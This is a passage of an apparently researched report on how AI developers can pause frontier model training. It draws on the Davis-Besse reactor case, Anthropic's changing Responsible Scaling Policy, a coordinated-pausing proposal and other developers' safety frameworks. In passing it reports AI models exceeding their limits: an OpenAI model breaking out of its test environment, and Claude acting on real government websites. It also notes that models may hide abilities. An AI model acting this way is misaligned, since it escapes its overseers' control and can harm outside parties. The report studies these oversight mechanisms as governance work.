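The commission's chairman, Meserve (2003), disputed much of this in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*. He said that safety had come first and that the bulletin had always allowed plants to justify a later date. He denied that the NRC needed absolute proof, and said it would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not made its case. He also argued that it was unfair to judge the decision by corrosion the staff did not know about.

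Meserve was right that the cracks were within the range the staff had predicted. But the staff had accepted the delay after estimating the risk of the accident they had in mind, and the lid had a worse fault that they had not considered. Tests had already shown that a leak of this kind could corrode steel at about 4 inches a year, though few NRC staff knew this. At that rate, the cavity could have grown by about half an inch in the 47 days after December 31.

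The desire to keep the reactor running had weakened the shutdown trigger years earlier. The task force criticized the plant for habitually treating the symptoms of problems to minimize disruption to production. Workers had only partly cleaned the lid during three refueling shutdowns, and the remaining acid deposits hid the nozzles. Yet a company newsletter announced in 2000 that workers had cleaned the lid successfully. In 2001, FirstEnergy gave the NRC photographs of nozzles that were free of deposits, but not the videos that showed how much acid remained.

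Another warning sign was that rust and boric acid kept clogging the filters of radiation monitors meant to help detect leaks. In November 1999, while this was happening, the NRC relaxed the requirements for keeping those monitors in service. Its project manager for the plant did not know about the clogged filters. The agency's regional office was focused on other plants and spent 1,422 hours inspecting Davis-Besse that year, compared with an average of 2,558 at the region's other single-reactor sites.

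### The restart in 2004

On March 13, 2002, eight days after workers found the cavity, the NRC sent FirstEnergy a letter listing what the company had to do next. One condition was to get the agency's approval before restarting, according to a later letter from the NRC (2002). Under the ordinary leak clause, FirstEnergy could have decided for itself to restart once it had repaired the leak.

The NRC then set up a special panel to oversee the plant. *Davis Besse Documentary* (2002), by the Ohio public broadcaster Ideastream, describes the panel's members as high-level officials from Washington and elsewhere in the country. According to the NRC's *0350 Oversight Panel for 2002*, they had to assess the plant's performance problems, monitor the repairs and judge whether the plant was ready to run.

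The NRC had detailed rules for stopping a reactor but had to improvise part of the restart process. Its procedure for creating such a panel required a formal finding of a significant performance problem, which the agency had not yet made. Managers used the procedure anyway, and the task force recommended removing that obstacle.

FirstEnergy submitted its analysis of the cause on April 18, 2002 (Bergendahl 2002, *Confirmatory Action Letter Response*), but did not request permission to restart until November 23, 2003 (NRC, *News and Correspondence for 2003*). Other problems at the plant caused part of the delay. In late 2003, the company was still reporting faults unrelated to the lid, including debris and defective coatings that could have impaired emergency cooling after an accident.

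The NRC approved the restart on March 8, 2004, a little over two years after the shutdown. A FirstEnergy spokesman had told Ideastream (2002) that repairing the lid would cost $5 million to $10 million and replacing it would cost $15 million to $20 million, including installation. The total cost was about $600 million, including the electricity the company bought while the plant was closed.

In 2005, the NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, then the agency's largest fine. The next year, the company agreed to pay another $28 million to settle a criminal case over false statements to the NRC. Together, these penalties were about 6 percent of what the shutdown had cost. That difference may help explain why the company resisted an inspection that could lead to a long closure.

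### What an AI developer could copy

A developer could write a similar clause for its training systems. For example, if any agent reached the internet without permission, staff would have to cut off its tools within five minutes, stop all inference by its model family within six hours, and lock every known copy of the weights within the following 30 hours. The developer would have to rehearse these steps to learn whether the deadlines were realistic. OpenAI took ten days to shut down a model family in July 2026. Its 30-minute rule now sets a deadline for deciding to pause, but the published version sets none for securing weights or finding related models.

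Limiting conditions could also apply to safeguards. If the software that monitors a training run failed, staff would have a fixed time to repair it before having to stop the run. OpenAI's Control Room already applies a stricter rule to inference by blocking all requests when it breaks down. It is also the closest equivalent to a scram, because it can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds.

Staff on duty need the authority to use these tools without first proving that the danger is real. On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's responders let a hacking test continue, and a clause with no exception for such tests would have required them to stop it. Managers would have to accept some false alarms, or staff would learn to avoid stopping anything expensive.

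Staff would still have to clean up after the agents once the stop took effect, as OpenAI's staff did in July 2026. A stolen password would remain usable until someone changed it, unlike a reactor's decay heat, which shrinks at a rate that engineers can calculate.

A developer could name an outside reviewer before any incident and agree that only the reviewer can approve resuming work. The decision to let Davis-Besse run into February suggests that the reviewer should also publish its reasons at the time of each decision. Before letting a developer delay a pause, the reviewer should ask whether the developer has shown that continuing is safe, rather than whether a disaster is likely before a certain date.

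Reactor rules are harder to copy where they depend on physics. Engineers can calculate how much pressure a vessel will withstand and how quickly a core will cool, and operators can confirm cold shutdown by reading a temperature. An AI developer has no single measurement that shows whether a model is dangerous. Its tests produce many scores, experts disagree about what they mean, and a model may hide some of its abilities.

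Developers can avoid some of this difficulty by setting limits on things they can check directly, such as whether monitoring is working, whether a test environment can reach the internet, and who can load the weights. These limits would not replace capability thresholds, but staff could enforce them at any hour without agreeing on how dangerous the model is.

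## Anthropic's pause commitment, from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic adopted a rule for pausing development in September 2023, long before it had a model that might require a pause. The rule was part of its frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). A reactor's technical specifications also set the conditions for stopping in advance, but a regulator approves those, whereas Anthropic can amend its own policy. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the general duty to pause, though it still delayed training its next model nine months later.

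### The 2023 duty to pause

The first version of the policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

For this to work, the tests had to give early warning. Anthropic planned to test a model every three months, and whenever its effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute combines the amount of computing used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. The tests were also meant to include a sixfold buffer, so that a model would fail them at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. A model that narrowly passed would be tested again after its effective compute had grown fourfold,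 when it would still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level.

Anthropic found this hard to do. In October 2024, it acknowledged finishing one round of tests three days late, in notes it still publishes alongside the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It also acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the buffer, because its methods could not predict capabilities that precisely. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

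In 2023, Anthropic promised to plan its finances for both a pause in scaling up its models and a long wait between training a model and releasing it. Partners would keep the models they already used while Anthropic worked on the missing safeguards. The promise mattered because a developer that cannot afford to stop has a strong reason to conclude that its safeguards are good enough. But Anthropic did not commit to a particular reserve or say how long a pause it should be able to afford.

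### Versions 2.0 to 2.2: interim measures and deletion

Anthropic kept the commitment in the next three versions. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

These versions gave more detail on what Anthropic would do if a model turned out to need safeguards the company did not yet have. It would start with interim measures, which had to provide the same level of assurance as the missing safeguards but could be quicker to set up. For example, it could block some of a deployed model's responses, use a less capable model for a dangerous subject, or protect the weights by moving them to an isolated network.

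If interim measures were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the deployed model and replace it with one below the capability threshold. If it could not secure the weights, it would delete them. Anthropic expected to need these stronger steps only rarely. Deletion would be hardest when it was most necessary, since a developer with poor security is less likely to know where all copies of the weights are.

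A separate rule covered pretraining. If a new model became as capable as one that already required stronger security, Anthropic would pause training until it had put that security in place and found it sufficient.

While Anthropic was adding these steps, it also relaxed some of the triggers, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Version 2.0 dropped the fixed buffer and extended the testing interval from three months to six, because frequent deadlines had left teams too little time to improve their tests. In 2023, a model able to copy itself and operate independently would automatically have required stronger safeguards, but from 2024 this ability led only to more testing and faster preparation.

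In May 2025, Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect for the first time. That month, version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people misusing it. That may be right, but a developer that writes its own security standard can shorten or avoid a pause by changing it.

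### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. It separates Anthropic's own plans from its more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic's own plans include a public roadmap of safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. The roadmap's goals are not firm commitments, but Anthropic publicly grades its progress on them.

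What remains of the duty to delay is in an appendix about competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sets out three situations, and version 3.4 keeps them almost word for word:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | When it may proceed |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment as needed | When it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
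| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To delay as needed | When its safeguards match or exceed theirs, as far as it can tell |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | At any time, since no delay is required |

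These promises do not cover the situation that Anthropic considers likely, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In such a race, the first promise does not apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and one careless competitor is enough to cancel the second. Unusually, the first promise would also let Anthropic resume work because a rival had caught up, even if Anthropic had not shown that its own model was safe.

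A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. In version 3.0, this meant the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic has revised the definition twice since then. It now requires the pace at which AI capabilities improve to double, for reasons that plausibly include automation, and the trend to seem likely to accelerate further. In the policy's example, effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year, so doubling the pace would fit two years of growth into one, for an increase of about 81-fold (9 × 9).

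Since April 2026, the policy has also made clear that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances. In version 3.4, the company writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the appendix does not cover, though this wording does not require it to. Anthropic described the change as a clarification, since nothing in version 3.0 had prevented it from pausing. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current when it updated its policy page on December 2.

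### Who decides, and how the versions compare

Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The officer is an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The two approve each Risk Report and any development plans that follow from it, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose, the board and the Trust must also approve the report.

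That does limit Anthropic's ability to argue that it should continue because others will. But the procedure is designed for reports that appear a few times a year. It sets no deadline for stopping a run and does not name anyone on duty who could stop one.

The table below scores each version on the six questions from the first section. "Yes" means the policy gives staff an answer they could use in a pause.

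| Question | Version 1.0 (2023) | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–25) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Partly: an officer oversees the policy, but nobody is named to order a pause | Yes: the chief executive and the officer | Yes: the same two, sometimes with the board and Trust | Yes: unchanged |
| What stops? | Partly: scaling, deployment or both | Partly: pretraining above a certain level, and deployment | Partly: development and deployment "as needed" | Partly: unchanged |
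| What happens to the weights? | No | Yes: isolation, then deletion | No | No |
| What happens to users? | Yes: partners keep their current models | Yes: restrictions, then a safer replacement | No | No |
| Whom does it tell? | No | Partly: the board, the Trust and the US government | Partly: the board, the Trust and readers of Risk Reports | Partly: the same, and the Trust can request an outside review |
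| What permits a restart? | Yes: the required safeguards are in place | Yes: they are in place and sufficient | Partly: risk contained, rivals matched or lead lost | Partly: the same, with no condition for other pauses |

If a partial answer counts as half a point, the 2023 version scores 3 out of 6, versions 2.0 to 2.2 score 5, and both 2026 versions score 2.5. The scores measure how fully Anthropic has planned a pause in writing, so a company with a low score could still act cautiously.

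### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that the overall danger from AI depends on what every developer does. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The one that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and with it some of its influence. This could make the world more dangerous than if it had carried on. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

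Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that it was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Anthropic could add safeguards as a precaution in such cases, but the evidence was too weak to persuade other companies or governments to do the same.

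A single company might also be unable to achieve the safeguards for the highest levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which concluded that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. If Anthropic had paused under the old policy to reach that standard, it might not have been able to end the pause on its own.

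The argument is strongest for a long or indefinite pause. A developer that stops for six weeks can still do safety research on its existing models and is unlikely to lose its place in the industry. The argument also applies mainly to dangers that other developers would create anyway. If a developer's own model is breaking out of its test environment, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, stopping that model prevents harm regardless of what competitors do.

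Any developer that believes it is more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody pauses. Anthropic tries to solve this by promising to match careful competitors, but that promise requires strong evidence about all of them, and developers keep much of their safety work secret.

Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that a pause could change what others do. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have developers resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland and Anthropic both doubt that a one-sided pause can last, but they disagree about whether it could lead to a wider one.

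### Had Anthropic bound itself?

Critics objected that Anthropic's staff had presented the pause as a binding pledge for more than two years, and that the company had withdrawn it. Anthropic's own documents support the first claim, including the opening of version 2.2 and the notes on version 2.0. The notes describe a more flexible policy that keeps "our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

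One reply is that Anthropic had always reserved the right to change the policy. *responsible scaling policy v3*, a post written in a personal capacity to defend the rewrite, points out that earlier versions warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But it also concedes that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

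Anthropic had never fully defined the safeguards for the higher levels, so it could have kept the pledge by writing definitions that were easy to meet. It replied that this would have been worse and contrary to the spirit of the policy, and that it preferred to acknowledge the problem openly.

Anthropic was entitled to make the change, and announcing it was more honest than quietly weakening the definitions. Still, the critics are right that the pledge was weaker than it had appeared. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the developer, and Anthropic restructured its policy, in its own words, "before we reach these higher levels". People may also have relied on the pledge. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many employees joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for, though he does not mention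 the pause.

The change soon mattered in practice. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold for automated research, although Anthropic was uncertain. The next day, it told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on its current models.

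Under version 2.2, crossing a similar threshold would have required safeguards that Anthropic had not finished defining, so it would probably have had to pause. Version 3.4 required a delay in only two situations, both described in the appendix, and neither seems to have applied. Amodei wrote that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no competitor would soon reach the same point. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), an essay by a critic, estimates that Anthropic would likely have a lead of less than a month to use for a pause. There was also no public evidence that every competitor could show its risks were contained.

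### What Anthropic did in 2026

Anthropic restricted its own models or tests several times in 2026, but only the delay in November was clearly a development pause.

In April, Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release because of the model's hacking ability, and gave selected organizations access for defensive work. The decision restricted who could use the model, but Anthropic could still train its successors.

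In August, Anthropic assessed its models and continued development. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the expected harm from known misalignment was low, and that severe, pervasive undetected misalignment was very unlikely. The case for continuing depended partly on safeguards described in the report, such as monitoring and isolated test environments. Under the policy, Anthropic must keep its practices in line with such descriptions or report noteworthy changes. If it weakened a safeguard, it would have to disclose the change, usually in a later report, but would not automatically have to stop development.

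According to the same report, progress had sped up by less than the factor of two that defines the research threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to a private version and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97, according to Zinner. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considers it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not. Such a small difference in an estimated rate is a poor basis for an automatic stop.

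In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. The suspension resembled the first restrictions OpenAI imposed in July, but it applied only to testing, so training could continue.

The November decision, unlike the one in April, delayed training. Amodei wrote in an essay of November 30 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January", mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, also describes a delay in training. Some other coverage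 was misleading. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause in general releases, which would have been more like the April decision.

Postponing a training run is still a development pause, just as a clinical hold can delay a drug trial that has not started. But it was easier than the stops at OpenAI because Anthropic had no half-trained model to secure and no agents to interrupt, and it could improve its security before there was anything new to steal.

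Amodei said no incident set off the delay and called it a proactive step to meet a higher standard. The decision on the research threshold, made earlier that month, may have contributed. The policy's two delay clauses do not seem to have required the pause, so Anthropic was using the freedom it had spelled out in April. The pause also showed that Anthropic was willing to stop alone for a limited time in a close race, even though it had argued against promising to do so.

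Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from model-building teams to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic will also try a 14-day wait before it uses a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a much longer version of this wait. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened, but this is weak evidence about the cost of pausing, since investors were reacting to the whole announcement less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut.

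Anthropic announced the scope and minimum length of the pause only after it had begun. Customers kept the models they already had. The condition for restarting is the least definite part. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", which means Anthropic both sets the standard and judges whether it has met it.

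## What other developers' policies say, measured against a published pausing procedure

Anthropic's delay in November 2026 left its rivals free to keep training. Three years earlier, *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett of GovAI, had proposed a procedure in which one developer's dangerous finding would stop similar work at all developers. The paper describes more of what happens during a pause than most developers' own policies do.

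### The five steps

1. The developer or an outside auditor tests a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If the model fails, its developer pauses.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer investigates the model and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume only when they reach a safety threshold.

During the pause, the developer stops training the model, including fine-tuning and RL, and postpones any scheduled runs. It does not release the model, and it restricts access to similar models that customers already use. It also stops publishing research that could help others build such a model, though Alaga and Schuett were less sure whether it should stop doing the research.

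They suggested that models might count as similar because of their architecture, size, training data or computing power, but they left the definition open. In July 2026, OpenAI had trouble finding every model related to one of its own. A rival would have to compare its models with one it had never seen, using details that the other developer would probably want to keep secret.

The developer could notify its rivals directly, announce the failure publicly, or tell a third party that passes the news on. It would then contain the model, for example by cutting it off from networks, and strengthen its defenses against theft. Next, it would find out why the model failed, try to make it safer, and decide who could use it and how. A third party would ideally oversee this work.

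Before the developer restarts, its model might have to pass harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed. Alaga and Schuett did not propose a specific threshold for stopping or restarting. They also addressed the risk that a developer might release a different model from the one its auditor approved. A cloud provider could check for this by comparing the two models' hashes.

### Four versions, from voluntary to compulsory

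The same five steps could rest on public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor or a law:

| | Voluntary | Agreement between developers | Shared auditor | Legal requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | Developers, outsiders or both | An outside auditor | The shared auditor | An outside auditor |
| How do rivals find out? | From public results | From the developer | From the auditor | From the regulator |
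| Who enforces the pause? | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | The other developers, with contractual penalties | The auditor | The regulator |
| Who permits a restart? | Each developer for itself | The developers together | The auditor | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Alaga and Schuett considered the voluntary version of their pausing procedure the weakest and wanted governments to require pauses eventually. In the meantime, they favored a shared auditor as a realistic compromise. In 2023, they thought only ARC Evals, now METR, could do the job.

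Each version has weaknesses. Under a contract, a developer could pay the penalty and keep training, so the penalty would have to be large, perhaps a share of revenue. With a shared auditor, developers would have to trust one organization with decisions that might cost them billions of dollars. With several auditors, a developer that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up, and a leading developer might do the same to hold back its competitors.

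A pause could also be followed by a sudden jump in capability. If developers spent the time improving their algorithms on small models, they could apply all the improvements at once when they returned to large ones. The scheme would therefore have to limit some research as well as large training runs. OpenAI's partial pause in August 2026 carried this risk, because smaller runs continued.

### The competition-law problem

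Competing companies generally may not agree to limit what they produce. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits those that unreasonably restrain trade. If the leading developers agreed to stop training, they would delay their products, and customers might pay more. Alaga and Schuett warned that US courts might not accept public safety as a defense.

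They suggested several ways to reduce the legal risk. Each developer could commit to pausing without discussing it with the others. A developer that found a dangerous capability could report it without mentioning its own plans or urging anyone else to stop. The developers could also communicate through an auditor or regulator, keep commercially sensitive details to themselves, and avoid retaliating against companies that did not take part.

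Independent commitments are probably the safest of these options. For example, Anthropic's promise to delay in certain situations depends on what its competitors do, but not on any agreement with them. The weakness is that each developer can change its commitment on its own, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

The legality of using a shared auditor is less certain. Alaga and Schuett, who are not competition lawyers, expected separate contracts with a third party to avoid the competition law problem. But competition authorities can treat companies that knowingly coordinate through an intermediary as if they had agreed directly. An auditor that only reported a failed test would carry less legal risk than one whose contracts required every developer to stop, but the pause would need that requirement to be effective.

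Governments could grant an exemption, as they have for some agreements in other industries, or require the pause themselves. Outside approval might also help, even if developers don't agree to pause together. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) proposes that a responsible third party sign off on a developer's decision to rapidly increase its models' capabilities. If the process were public, rivals could see that the developer was not racing ahead recklessly and would have less reason to race themselves.

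### What the scheme leaves out

Alaga and Schuett propose that developers restrict access to similar models already in use, but do not explain how to do this when customers are paying for them. Their scheme includes no notice period, fallback model or refund. It also sets no deadlines for the steps and does not specify who inside a company can order a pause.

The paper's instructions on weights cover containment and protection from theft, but not finding every copy, changing encryption keys or deciding whether to delete anything. Those tasks took up much of OpenAI's effort in July 2026. The paper also repeats earlier researchers' advice that developers should plan other work for idle chips and avoid promising release dates.

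Employees appear in the scheme mainly as possible whistleblowers. It does not cover what researchers would do while their projects were stopped.

### What developers promise about halting training

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 developers' frontier safety policies. As of December 2025, nine of the policies set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. None of the 12 developers was Chinese, though a Chinese developer may have published a policy since then. Several of the policies have also changed, some becoming stricter and others looser.

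Microsoft has one of the clearest pause clauses. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which has the same title as an OpenAI document, the company promises to "pause development and deployment" if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. The pause lasts until "mitigation practices evolve to meet the risk". Microsoft runs its first tests during pretraining, so it could discover a problem before a training run is finished. But the framework covers only models that Microsoft develops or substantially fine-tunes, so it would not require a pause over an OpenAI model that Microsoft resells.

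Meta used to have a similarly direct rule. Its earlier policy, which AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025) dates to February 3, 2025, had the instruction "Stop development" for models at the critical level. In April 2026, when it published *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta replaced that policy with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, where the instruction is "Develop with Mitigations".

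Meta's new condition for continuing development is in some ways stricter than the old one, although the new label sounds weaker. Under the old policy, Meta would not develop the model further until it had "identified" adequate mitigations. The new policy requires safeguards to be "defined, implemented and validated" first, and they must reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta also broadened the critical level, which a model used to reach only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model can now also reach it if continued development could "substantially contribute" to one. If Meta followed the new policy literally, it would have to stop in some cases where the old policy would have let it continue.

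Google DeepMind has moved away from setting conditions on further development. METR counted version 3.0 of its policy among the eight with conditions for halting development, because it described when the risk would be acceptable for "further development or deployment". In April 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) specified that safeguards against misuse are required "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". The rule for models that can automate AI research covers high-risk internal uses but also exempts further development. The passage METR quoted from version 3.0 on these models had no such exemption.

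The framework still implies that Google DeepMind should not continue development if the security of the model's weights is inadequate, but it does not explicitly require the company to halt a training run. The company can also judge its security adequate because it matches what other developers apply to similar models.

Google DeepMind tries to avoid needing a pause by setting alert thresholds slightly below its main capability thresholds. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a response plan, which gives it time to add safeguards. The plan can also include moving the alert threshold if the model still seems far enough from the dangerous level. This may be reasonable when a test turns out to be too sensitive, but it also lets the company respond to an alert by moving the threshold that triggered it.

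METR did not list xAI among the developers with conditions for halting development. At the time, xAI's policy had numerical limits for release, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. In a new framework that took effect on June 30, 2026, xAI (2026) promised to proceed with development, release or use only if the risks were "acceptable". The wording closely follows the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. The new rule covers training, but the framework's section on accepting risk has no figure comparable to the old limit, so the rule depends more on xAI's judgment.

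METR quoted a rule under which Amazon will not deploy a model at a critical threshold if it cannot reduce the risk, until it has "identified and implemented" further safeguards. METR did not count this limit on deployment as a condition for halting development.

Some smaller developers had more specific triggers. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, would pause development of a model's capabilities if it could not achieve the necessary level of security. Magic, a US developer of coding models, promised to halt further development if its models scored above a set threshold on a coding test before Magic had adequate tests for dangerous capabilities. Like many clinical holds, Magic's rule would stop work because safety information was missing.

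### The policies compared

The table lists the main provisions that would apply in a pause. Amazon's entries come from passages METR quoted in December 2025. OpenAI's entries refer to its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's refer to version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Developer | Halting training | Securing weights | Deployed models and customers | Whom it tells | Who decides | Condition for continuing or restarting |
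|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "halt further development" at the Critical level | Not in the halt clause | Not in the halt clause | The public, for major deployments | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Safeguards and security controls "specified" |
| Anthropic | Delay "as needed" in two situations; optional in others | No step for a pause | No step for a pause | The board, the Trust and readers of Risk Reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk contained, rivals matched or lead lost |
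| Google DeepMind | No explicit halt | A recommended security level for each threshold | Reviews safeguards after release; no withdrawal step | "aim to share" information with governments in serious cases | An "appropriate governance function", for deployment | Adequate security, for further development |
| Meta | "Develop with Mitigations" at the critical level | "heightened access controls" | May review safeguards periodically | The public, through updated reports after major incidents | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | Safeguards "defined, implemented and validated" |
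| Microsoft | "pause development and deployment" | Encryption and restricted access for high-risk models | Covered by the pause clause, without details | Regulators and "impacted customers as appropriate" | Executive officers or their delegates, for deployment | "mitigation practices evolve to meet the risk" |
| Amazon | Not a condition in METR's count | Security measures at critical thresholds | "will not deploy" without adequate safeguards | Internal staff, through incident escalation | The development team applies safeguards | Safeguards "identified and implemented", for deployment |
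| xAI | Proceeds only if risks are "acceptable" | Encryption, access controls and monitoring | May "temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | Authorities, when the law requires it | "risk owners" monitor for incidents | Acceptable risk; after a shutdown, a "more targeted response" |

These developers give more detail on protecting weights than on most other steps. Microsoft allows only core research, safety and security teams to access the weights of its most capable models. For models at the critical level, it expects to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how quickly data can leave the network. Google DeepMind recommends its highest level of security for a model that can fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams, but stresses that the whole field would have to adopt that level.

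Meta acknowledges in its policy that strictly limiting access to a model's weights can be "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because too few people could then work on the model. A developer might therefore have to stop training to secure its weights, even if its policy treats these as separate steps. But for models at the critical level, Meta promises tighter access controls only where "technically feasible and commercially practicable", so it could keep access wider if tightening it would cost too much.

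The provisions for deployed models are less detailed. Microsoft's pause on deployment could mean withdrawing a model from customers or only delaying the next release. xAI is more explicit about shutting down a running system, but says only that it "may" do so. Microsoft promises to report serious incidents to affected customers where appropriate, which is more than Alaga and Schuett's scheme requires. However, Microsoft does not offer those customers a substitute model.

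Most of the decision-makers named in these policies approve releases. Meta has its Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk assign a model's risk level, which determines what happens next. Google DeepMind's governance section is a single paragraph that names no position, so an engineer who saw a dangerous result at night could not learn from it whom to call or who could stop the run. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the April update, calls the section "thin" and finds that the framework still depends on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

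### What happens when a rival's model is dangerous

These policies include little that resembles Alaga and Schuett's third step. Under its policy, Google DeepMind may consider sharing information with outside organizations, which could include other developers, but it does not promise to warn them or to pause because a rival's model has failed a test.

A rival releasing a dangerous model can even make it easier for Google DeepMind to release a model of its own. When the company assesses a release, it considers whether similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public. If they are, it reasons that its own model would add little risk. Microsoft also considers how much a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, including open models. OpenAI's exception for releases by other developers, described earlier, rests on similar reasoning.

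Taking a rival's public model into account makes sense for a single release, since withholding a model does little good if attackers can already use an equivalent. But if every developer reasons this way, the first careless release can weaken everyone's safeguards. Under coordinated pausing, all developers would stop once a dangerous capability was discovered. The two approaches could be combined by letting a developer count a rival's public model when it assesses a release, but not when it decides whether its own training is safe, because a rival's release does not affect that.

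### Staff whose work stops

A developer also needs its employees' cooperation to pause. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a forum post by a writer who claims no inside knowledge of the companies, argues that researchers who train frontier models would have strong reasons to resist, since a pause could leave them without a project or a clear role. They often have high status and long-standing connections in the company, so they could rally colleagues against the decision. OpenAI's employees showed this kind of power in 2023, when most of them threatened to leave after the board fired Sam Altman.

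Employees who left a paused developer could take their skills and knowledge to one that had not paused. This would weaken the more cautious company and help the other reach dangerous capabilities sooner. Managers who feared losing their best researchers might also decide not to pause.

The post recommends preparing employees well in advance. A developer could keep an up-to-date plan for moving them to other work and warn them when a pause becomes likely, perhaps using an internal prediction market to estimate the probability. Unhappy employees could take paid leave, for several years if necessary. One commenter suggested giving everyone a "pause role", a project or team to join if their normal work stopped.

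Another commenter recommended paying employees mainly in cash, because those paid largely in company shares may lose money if a pause reduces the company's value. A developer could also buy back some of their shares. This would make a pause easier to accept but more expensive to prepare for.

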